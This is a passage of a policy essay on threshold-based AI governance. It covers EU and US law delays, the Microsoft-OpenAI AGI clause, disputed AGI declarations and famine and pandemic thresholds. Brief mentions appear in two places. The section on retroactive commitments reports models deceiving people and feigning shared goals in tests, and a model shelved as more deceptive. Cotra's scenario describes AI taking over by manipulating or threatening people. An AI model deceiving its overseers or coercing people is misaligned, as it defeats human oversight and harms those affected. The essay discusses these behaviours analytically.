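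Karnofsky is right that efforts to slow AI had even less success. None of the four measures caps the size of a training run or requires a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress have called for a moratorium on data centres, but Congress has not enacted one. Prohibitions also had little success. New York's legislature voted in June 2025 to bar developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten RAISE Act omits this ban.

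In their AI laws, the legislatures of California and New York both describe company frameworks as an established "industry best practice" and then make them compulsory. Lawmakers therefore copied from the voluntary policies, but mainly the duty to publish a framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier draft of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans.

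SB 1047 is the hardest case for both men. It would have imposed direct duties on companies and exposed them to lawsuits, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it, which suggests more support for strong regulation than Karnofsky allows. But the legislature passed it while work on if-then commitments was at its height, so that work had not deprived direct regulation of supporters. The bill also relied on written safety protocols much like the companies' own, so each side can cite part of it as evidence for its view.

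Habryka's claim about displaced effort is harder to check, because nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for liability or audits. He estimated that around 60% of talent and funding had moved to the conditional plan, but this was a personal impression. Karnofsky replied that work on testing models had begun before if-then commitments and had other uses. In the same exchange, Habryka lowered his estimate of the scaling policy's effect at Anthropic, saying it had driven between 15% and 20% of the company's safety work.

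The laws are not evidence of whether a pause in 2023 would have wasted time, because no government tried one. Habryka also answered that he had wanted gradual restraints that would make a later halt easier to agree on, not a sudden pause that year. Karnofsky's point about lost research is much weaker against those restraints, because a liability rule or a compulsory audit would have left researchers free to study each new model.

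### Deadlines that moved

Tying a duty to a date avoids arguments over whether a model has reached a threshold, but legislators can move the date. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems depend on how people use AI, for instance to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

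Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development.

The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. It delayed the start date for standalone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

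The Commission originally proposed a trigger for high-risk duties. They would have started after it decided that standards or other compliance tools were ready, within six months for standalone systems and within a year for AI in products, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The proposal also set latest possible start dates. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament did not want the start to depend on a Commission decision, and the final regulation made those latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the EU can no longer start early if the standards arrive sooner than expected.

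Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay doesn't fix that. Supporters of the Act also have reason to worry, because legislators who have moved a deadline once can do it again.

Late standards do not fully explain the postponement. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the rules for those models took effect on schedule. Developers could use a voluntary code of practice as a guide to compliance. The rules for high-risk systems may have been postponed because many businesses of all sizes provide these systems and each country needs its own authorities to supervise them, whereas only a few large companies build frontier models.

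The same package shows how quickly the EU can act on harm that people can already see. It added a ban, which applied from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That was about four months after the amendments came into force. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps as an urgent reason for the ban.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect long after legislators voted on it, with about 18 months between the vote in June 2025 and the start date in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster describes the January 2027 date as a delay that gives developers more time to comply. Neither New York's nor the EU's legislators justified the delay by arguing that AI had yet to reach some level of capability, so a law can take effect late even without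 threshold framing.

### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

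Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

The warning has focused attention at the top of government. A prime minister has taken personal charge of the subject and linked it to an event with a known date. The value of this depends on the staff, money and powers that follow, none of which was visible within a week of the speech.

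Agreeing on principles before passing a law is likely to cause delay. Suppose countries agree on the principles in December 2027, at the end of Britain's presidency, and that a law and a working regulator then take two years. Legal duties in Britain would begin at the end of 2029. That would be after the tipping point, if it is as close as Burnham fears.

Burnham used the tipping point as a reason to hurry, so threshold framing does not explain that delay. He appears to have put the bill second because other countries need to act. There is a case for this, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and British rules alone would have limited reach. Other governments may also be receptive. A week before the speech, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was interested in a global agreement after the US midterm elections.

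But agreed principles may not change what countries do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, most players broke their pledges when they did not know where the danger began, and nobody can say where Burnham's tipping point lies either. A compact would also need a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations.

Britain could negotiate and legislate at the same time. Requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and hiring inspectors do not require other countries' consent. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The governor had signed it only three months earlier, with no federal law or treaty in place. A short British bill on the same subjects could give ministers the power to add stricter duties later, once they know what the G20 will accept.

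## Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on whether AGI had arrived, though no known law does. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and in return got access only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether AI outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". This definition was too vague for a contract because honest lawyers could disagree about whether a system met it.

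*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a financial test that the companies added next. Under a 2023 agreement, reported by The Information in December 2024, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but OpenAI could still have claimed that a system was able to earn the money before the system had earned it. The target was also distant, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

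Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early because of one impressive model. Microsoft (2025) announced that, under a new agreement the two companies signed that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The announcement gave no test for the panel to apply.

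OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the expert panel. OpenAI was paying about 20% of its revenue and could stop once the panel confirmed AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, each year the panel spent arguing would cost it $6 billion.

The companies' chief executives also seemed to have different ideas of AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. OpenAI could have asked the panel to end the payments immediately under Altman's standard, but the payments might have continued for decades under Nadella's.

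In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with fixed dates. Microsoft will keep its licence until 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both interpret this wording as the end of the AGI clause.

| Agreement | How the companies would identify AGI | What would change at AGI |
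|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides | Microsoft gets no rights to the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights end, though it reportedly keeps access to anything developed by 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and Microsoft loses its exclusive rights and its access to research methods (the latter by 2030 at the latest) |
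| April 2026 | They no longer need to | Nothing |

### Why both companies preferred a date

Microsoft (2026) gave certainty and predictability as reasons for the new agreement. The agreement also meant that Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI could withdraw technology by declaring AGI, according to Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, so OpenAI could sell its models through other cloud companies, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The agreement also limited OpenAI's total payments, which would make its finances easier to explain to investors when it went public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) adds that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's products.

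Insurers have also had trouble with vague triggers. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after rare disasters, and Reuters describes a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered after a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. But a storm can destroy a town without reaching the required speed at the measuring station, just as a dangerous model can stay below a compute threshold.

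A fixed date works well for sharing revenue because the worst outcome is that one company pays more than it would have under a perfect test. It works less well for a safeguard because a dangerous model may appear before the date. Safety planners can still set fixed dates for work that will be useful whenever the danger comes, such as hiring inspectors, but they also need a way to respond if AI progresses faster than expected.

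The AGI clause had also served a public purpose. OpenAI began as a non-profit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone, and the clause would have kept AGI out of Microsoft's control. OpenAI and Microsoft weakened this protection in October 2025 and removed it six months later. Like Anthropic with its stricter commitments, they loosened a demanding rule as the threshold seemed to get closer. Commercial interests are enough to explain their decision, and there is no sign that either company had come to see AGI as less risky.

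### The announcements of September 2026

Four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released Astra. At a press briefing on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In an interview, he said he personally thought AGI was here.

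Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way, so Huang had a commercial reason to celebrate. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents.

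According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Elon Musk had predicted on 1 September that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically changing the world. This was closer to a test for AGI, and by that standard AGI was still more than a year away. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists also disputed OpenAI's claim.

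The AGI Society, which runs an AGI research conference and journal, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

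Astra did extremely well on some tests, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. But it scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models complete tasks through a computer's command line. Nobody had tried Astra on several of the older proposed tests. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

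ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI software that also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. (Huxiu's commentary gives the higher score as 98.55%.) A rule that took effect at 80% would therefore have covered Astra when tested with OpenAI's software but not with the standard software. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

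Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AGI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed in advance on a test for general intelligence. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI able to do at least eight would provide strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus cited this list in his reply to Huang.

The AGI Society also raises the question of which system should get the credit. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The result is better evidence of what OpenAI could do with all its models than of whether Astra alone was AGI.

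### What changed after the announcements

No law, safety duty or company safety rule is known to have changed because Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had already restricted Astra's most dangerous uses because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and did not amount to clearance for release. The European Union had no check before release.

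Two provisions of the October 2025 agreement had some bearing on safety. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", and limits on computation would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's April announcement mentions neither provision, though the contract may still include them.

Brockman could therefore welcome the AGI era without triggering any obligation. If he had made the same remark while the October 2025 agreement was in force, Microsoft might have asked whether it was a formal declaration, which the panel would have had to verify. People are likely to use a word more freely when using it has no consequences, although the release of a much stronger model also explains his timing.

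No developer is known to have made a safeguard conditional on AGI, so these events don't show that waiting for AGI delayed one. They do show that if a developer had set such a condition, its critics could quote Brockman to demand the safeguard immediately, and its lawyers could quote the AGI Society to reply that nobody knows how to test for AGI.

### How definitions affect policy advice

Definitions can influence decisions even when no rule depends on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes how much forecasts depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

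In their review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI with a given capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Sarma and colleagues think safety and security measures should respond to capability, because a system can be dangerous before many people use it. Governments can wait longer on education and employment policy and adjust it as they see what happens to jobs.

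A minister who asks "when will AGI arrive?" may get an answer about the wrong stage of AI development. If an economist answers with the date when AI will transform the economy, and the minister uses that date to plan protections against model theft, the protections will come far too late.

The review cites a series of wargames as evidence that definitions change advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same exercise, in which participants acted as senior American officials and advised the president. They first learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

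Participants had to judge whether the company's claim was true and what it would mean. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

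The exercises cannot establish that definitions change advice, although Sarma and colleagues treat them as a direct demonstration of this, because the organisers did not assign definitions at random. Someone who already feared China may have favoured a definition in which AGI decides the contest between the two countries, so the fear may have shaped both the definition and the advice. RAND could test the effect of the definition by giving half the groups one definition and half another, with everything else the same. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way of practising for a crisis, and they seem better suited to that than to measuring causes.

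In the wargames, believing that a threshold was close made some participants want to act faster, but they also wanted to speed up American AI. They often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive government data for AI companies. Threshold framing can therefore focus attention and hasten action without hastening safety measures.

### Agreement on a word, but not on a goal

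Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus". People who say they are working towards AGI may want quite different things, and they have less reason to discuss the differences because they seem to agree. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, worked together for years under a contract about AGI while their leaders looked for very different signs of it.

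Another part of the argument concerns delay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for relying on a general system's flexibility to put off important engineering, scientific or social decisions. For instance, a hospital that buys a general-purpose assistant may never decide which tasks it should do or how staff will check its work. They argue that this happens but do not measure how often, so their paper supports the claim about delay mainly by suggesting a mechanism.

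The computer scientist Pei Wang said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it would be "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

Some advocates of a pause object instead that people keep passing thresholds without acting. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, in which AI companies ask what limits they would have set in 2020, check whether models have crossed them, and do now what they would have promised then. For example, a developer in 2020 might have agreed to stop if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done both in tests. On this view, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have adopted them.

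The argument helps counter the "frog-boiling" that Painter worried about, since behaviour that would have shocked researchers in 2020 may become routine after five years of small improvements. These advocates think a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it is unclear whether the system has crossed the old line. Anthropic used a similar burden of proof when it activated its safeguards against biological weapons.

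But nobody made these promises, so anyone choosing them now can pick the lines that models have crossed and leave out the rest. People in 2020 also had less reason to choose carefully. The median forecast on the site Metaculus put AGI at about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues, and it is easy to promise a costly pause when the date seems 50 years away. Some of the lines may also have been poor guides to danger. A weak model that lies in a test is worth studying but may not be able to hurt anyone.

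Companies have not completely ignored such behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive, after alignment tests. But that decision stopped one model, while a retroactive commitment would stop development, possibly for a very long time, given how much safety researchers disagree. It might be better to use the idea to write down today's limits with a date, so that nobody in 2030 has to guess what people in 2026 would have found unacceptable.

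A vague word can still be useful for getting people's attention. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and accepts that the vagueness did little harm when all of them were far away. Twenty years ago, the term helped people talk about machines far more capable than the spam filters of the time. People also organise around other fuzzy concepts, such as justice and freedom.

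The example of the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI supports this defence, because Congress used the vague term "AGI" only to describe the committee's subject and set a calendar date as the deadline. Using the term to name a subject is much safer than using it to trigger a duty. Even then, if famous executives keep announcing that AGI has arrived and daily life goes on as before, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary and stop taking the term seriously.

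### Naming the milestone instead

Toner thinks AI now meets some definitions of AGI but falls far short of others. She advises anyone who expects AI to change the world at a certain point to name that point and explain why it matters. Her four examples of such points would all have serious consequences, but people could expect more warning of some than of others.

| Milestone | Why it matters | What people could observe beforehand |
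|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | It could start an intelligence explosion | The share of research that AI does inside each company |
| AI is as adaptable as humans | It could cause massive and permanent job losses | How quickly AI learns unfamiliar jobs |
| AI is self-sufficient | It would no longer need people | Robots running power plants, mines and chip factories |
| AI is conscious or deserves moral status | People would have to treat it very differently | No agreed sign |

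The milestone for AI research has the clearest connection to an early safeguard. Companies can record how much of that research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI has substantially automated more than half of it. But outsiders depend on the companies for the figures, and a company may not want to publish evidence that would invite regulation. Even a specific milestone can be hard to define, as Anthropic's repeated rewording of its research threshold shows.

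Adaptability is easier for outsiders to test, although Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the result can depend on the set-up. A government would have to decide in advance how to treat a system that might be conscious, because it could not wait to observe consciousness.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra examines AI self-sufficiency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to use robots to repair their own power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years and will more likely than not reach it within ten.

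This definition has an advantage over most definitions of AGI because it depends on physical machinery as well as test scores. Inspectors can visit a chip factory and count the people who work there. They could also run a partial test by leaving a data centre and its power plant to AI for a month. The definition also reveals real disagreements, since someone who says AGI is already here may think it absurd that AI could survive without humans by 2036.

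Self-sufficiency, however, would come much too late to serve as a trigger for safety measures. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work, a few people remain, and nobody is sure whether they are still needed. She also thinks AI could take over the world while it still relied on people for physical tasks, by manipulating or threatening them. She therefore says developers should not wait for a clearly self-sufficient AI before adopting alignment and control measures. The milestone is more useful for working backwards to identify the steps a misaligned AI would take towards independence and watch for them.

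Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners also reassess once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, a milestone that has little to do with AGI and may be the easiest of the specific proposals to observe early. Suppose such a project takes 120 hours and the assumptions of the earlier example hold: danger begins with 1,000-hour projects, capability doubles every four months, and tests show half of true capability. A model that just passes the 120-hour test can then complete 240-hour projects, so danger is about eight months away. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be roughly four months late, or almost seven if the model had reached that level just after the previous quarterly test. To finish on time, the developer would have to start at the earlier example's 37-hour trigger, which is about one working week.

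## Thresholds in famine, disease, embryo research and computing

AI companies have used capability thresholds only since 2023. Other fields have worked with thresholds for decades, and in four well-known cases the date of action can be compared with the date of the harm. In famines and epidemics, someone has to detect that conditions have crossed the threshold, while the limit on embryo research and the deadline for the year 2000 computer problem were known in advance.

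### Famine in Somalia

Aid agencies rate hunger using the five-phase Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), in which phase 5 is famine. *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), a guide from the US-founded warning network FEWS NET, defines an area as in famine when at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease.

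The last criterion is a death rate, so nobody can declare a famine until many people have died. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) puts the death rate in phase 4, "emergency", at one to two per 10,000 people a day. In a region of a million people, a rate of 1.9 means 5,700 deaths a month, compared with 2,100 at 0.7, the typical rate in southern Somalia. The crisis would therefore be killing 3,600 people a month without counting as a famine.

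Measuring the death rate takes time too. Surveyors usually ask households about deaths over the previous three months, so they get an average for that period. If the death rate is rising steadily, this average reaches the famine threshold about 45 days after the true rate does. A committee of independent experts must now review any famine classification, which typically takes another two to three weeks. A declaration would therefore come about two months after the death rate crossed the threshold, even if the survey were perfectly timed.

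Somalia had plenty of warning before the 2011 famine. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, lists more than a dozen alerts. In August 2010, FEWS NET warned that La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa, could ruin the next harvest. In November, it said that supporting farmers and herders before the crisis could soften the effects. On 15 March 2011, it predicted famine in parts of southern Somalia in the worst case. The United Nations declared famine in two areas on 20 July, 11 months after the first warning, and in further areas over the next two months.

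Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the crisis caused 258,000 deaths beyond the normal number between October 2010 and April 2012. About half were children under five. Two other ways of estimating normal mortality, which they trusted less, gave totals as low as 143,000. On their main estimate, excess deaths began nine months before the famine declaration and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011. That implies more than 50,000 excess deaths in the 11 weeks before the declaration.

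According to Mmegi's *Somali femine killed 260 000*, UN food official Rudi van Aaken told the BBC that about half of the deaths came before the famine was declared. That would be about 129,000 people. Half is a round figure, but it fits the monthly estimates, since it would require at most about 11,000 excess deaths a month from October to April.

Funding rose after the declaration. According to the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, donors provided $94 million in the four months before July 2011 and $1,028 million in the four months starting in July. Food and medicine arrived later still. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an Australian government evaluation, notes that large relief programmes started only after the funding had increased.

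The harm therefore came first, and donors could have acted earlier. It is less clear whether they waited because nobody had declared a famine. ENN's *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought*, a summary of a report by Oxfam and Save the Children, says governments and agencies all wanted to be certain of a crisis before responding on a large scale. In Health Policy Watch's *Famine is at the door in Somalia, UN warns*, José López of the IPC complains that decision-makers still want to know whether there is a famine before they do enough.

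But the delay had other strong causes. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, blame the war and the politics around it. The World Food Programme had left the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the area, then banned the agency from returning. Aid workers feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law for working in al-Shabaab territory. Funding for the region had halved since 2008.

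Donors found a way around the legal problem at about the time of the declaration, so the declaration can't explain the whole rise in funding. Bailey adds in *Managing Famine Risk* that waiting was often politically rational. A government that pays early may be criticized for wasting money, and if it waits, another donor may pay instead. The high threshold was probably one cause of the delay, and it also gave an excuse to donors who had other reasons to wait.

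### Releasing money on a forecast

Funding has not surged again as it did in 2011. The Feinstein International Center examined 16 famine declarations, warnings and related findings from 2011 to 2022. Funding for the affected country rose after seven of them and fell after nine. When the UN declared famine in part of South Sudan in 2017, funding was about 45% higher over the next four months than over the previous four.

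Funding roughly tripled after two warnings about Somalia: a forecast of famine in January 2017 and a less certain "risk of famine" statement in April 2022. This is some evidence that donors can act on a forecast. However, most donors settle most of their budgets long before a warning. The funding totals also cover whole countries, so they don't show how much money went to the threatened areas.

*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that drought caused 79,600 excess deaths in 2017–2019 and 71,100 between January 2022 and June 2024, though the second figure could be anywhere from 28,200 to 125,100. Together, the central estimates come to more than half the death toll of the 2010–2012 disaster. Nobody declared a famine in either period, so a government that judged its success by whether the country stayed below the famine threshold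 would have counted both crises as successes.

There was also a dispute over whether Somalia had stayed below the famine threshold. In the December 2022 statement *Famine already present and killing tens of thousands in Somalia*, Mohamed Abdi, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council's country office, argued that famine had begun but that experts lacked the data to confirm it. Fighting had kept the organisation out of half of the worst-affected areas in the south. War can thus both cause a famine and keep out the surveyors needed to confirm it. The IPC now allows a finding of "famine likely" where data are limited, which lowers the burden of proof somewhat.

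Seal and Bailey proposed releasing money automatically when a warning reached an agreed level, so that politicians would not have to decide each time. The UN's emergency fund tried this in Somalia in 2020, releasing $15 million because of forecasts of worsening hunger. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union, pays governments according to a model of rainfall and its effects on crops.

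An automatic trigger can also fail. When drought hit Malawi in 2016, the government declared a disaster, but the insurer's model initially estimated that too few people were affected to trigger a payment. The model assumed that farmers grew a slower-maturing type of maize than most had planted. After correcting this assumption, the insurer agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the harvest had failed.

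Another possibility is to act at phase 4. Kim (2026), in *Hearing the Alarm*, studied Afghanistan's 34 provinces from 2017 to 2022, comparing changes in aid to provinces that entered phase 4 with changes in aid to those that had not. Aid rose quickly after the classification, but the increase faded within months and fell far short of what people needed. Only 22% of the aid records named a province, so Kim could trace only part of the money. The study suggests that a lower threshold can bring aid sooner, but that the aid may still be too little.

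Some experts oppose making famine easier to declare. In Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, Luca Russo, who chairs the IPC's steering committee, warns that if a declaration turns out to be wrong, people will not listen to the next one. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET thinks the problem is the world's obsession with the famine threshold.

The Oxfam and Save the Children report describes how agencies could avoid making their whole response depend on one declaration. When a forecast is still weak, they could start cheap preparations such as checking wells, storing supplies nearby and signing agreements with money-transfer companies, then spend more as the crisis became more likely. An AI developer follows the same plan if it builds a safeguard at a low trigger and switches it on at a higher one.

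### Pandemics and health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had trouble with what its thresholds measure and with what happens after it announces that an outbreak has crossed them. In 2009, its six-phase influenza scale measured how widely a virus had spread and set no minimum severity. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions.

A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in spring 2009. By May, it was spreading in several regions, but most patients recovered without treatment. Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. WHO declared one on 11 June, when countries had confirmed about 29,000 cases and 144 deaths.

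The announcement triggered contracts that some European governments had signed to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated only about 6 million people. Critics accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to suit vaccine makers, pointing out that in May it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal definition.

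In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision. But it criticised the scale as needlessly complex and WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe severity. It was unclear even from the death toll whether the response had been excessive. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, while researchers later estimated about 284,000 in the first year. In 2013, WHO told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments instead of its global phase.

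This dispute is good evidence that a threshold can lead to arguments over definitions. People agreed fairly well on where the virus was, but they disagreed about whether to call a widespread, usually mild disease a "pandemic", and governments had tied large purchases to that word.

WHO has a separate legal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern", which has no numerical test. WHO's director-general, advised by an expert committee, decides whether an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response.

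The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, and health officials identified the disease in March 2014. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating patients, warned that the outbreak was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after countries had reported 932 deaths. Internal documents later published by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. Other governments often respond to a declaration by restricting travel and trade.

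The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people, so only about 8% of the deaths came before the declaration. The delay still mattered because the disease was spreading exponentially. If cases double every month, health workers who arrive two months late face an outbreak four times as large.

WHO acted faster on Covid-19. Its advisers were divided when they met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and it declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no known deaths outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of Covid-19, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

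But the panel was more critical of what governments did next. Many waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases reported, WHO described Covid-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal force in its emergency rules at the time. Governments in Europe and North America adopted most of their strict measures in the following two weeks, although rising deaths and crowded Italian hospitals probably influenced them more than the word did.

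Detecting a threshold early can therefore still achieve little if nobody has agreed on how to respond. WHO can advise governments to test travellers or stock up on protective equipment, but it cannot make them do it.

Many experts also objected that the alarm could only be on or off. Officials who thought an outbreak was serious but not yet an emergency had no formal warning to issue. After the Ebola epidemic, a review panel recommended an intermediate level, and the Covid-19 committee raised the idea again in January 2020.

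In June 2024, WHO's member states added a level above the existing international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". It is an international emergency caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing all this. Negotiators had considered a lower "early action alert" but left it out. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. Because the definition includes diseases "at high risk" of having these effects, WHO can act on a forecast, but the new level doesn't cover outbreaks that fall short of an international emergency.

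### The 14-day limit on embryo research

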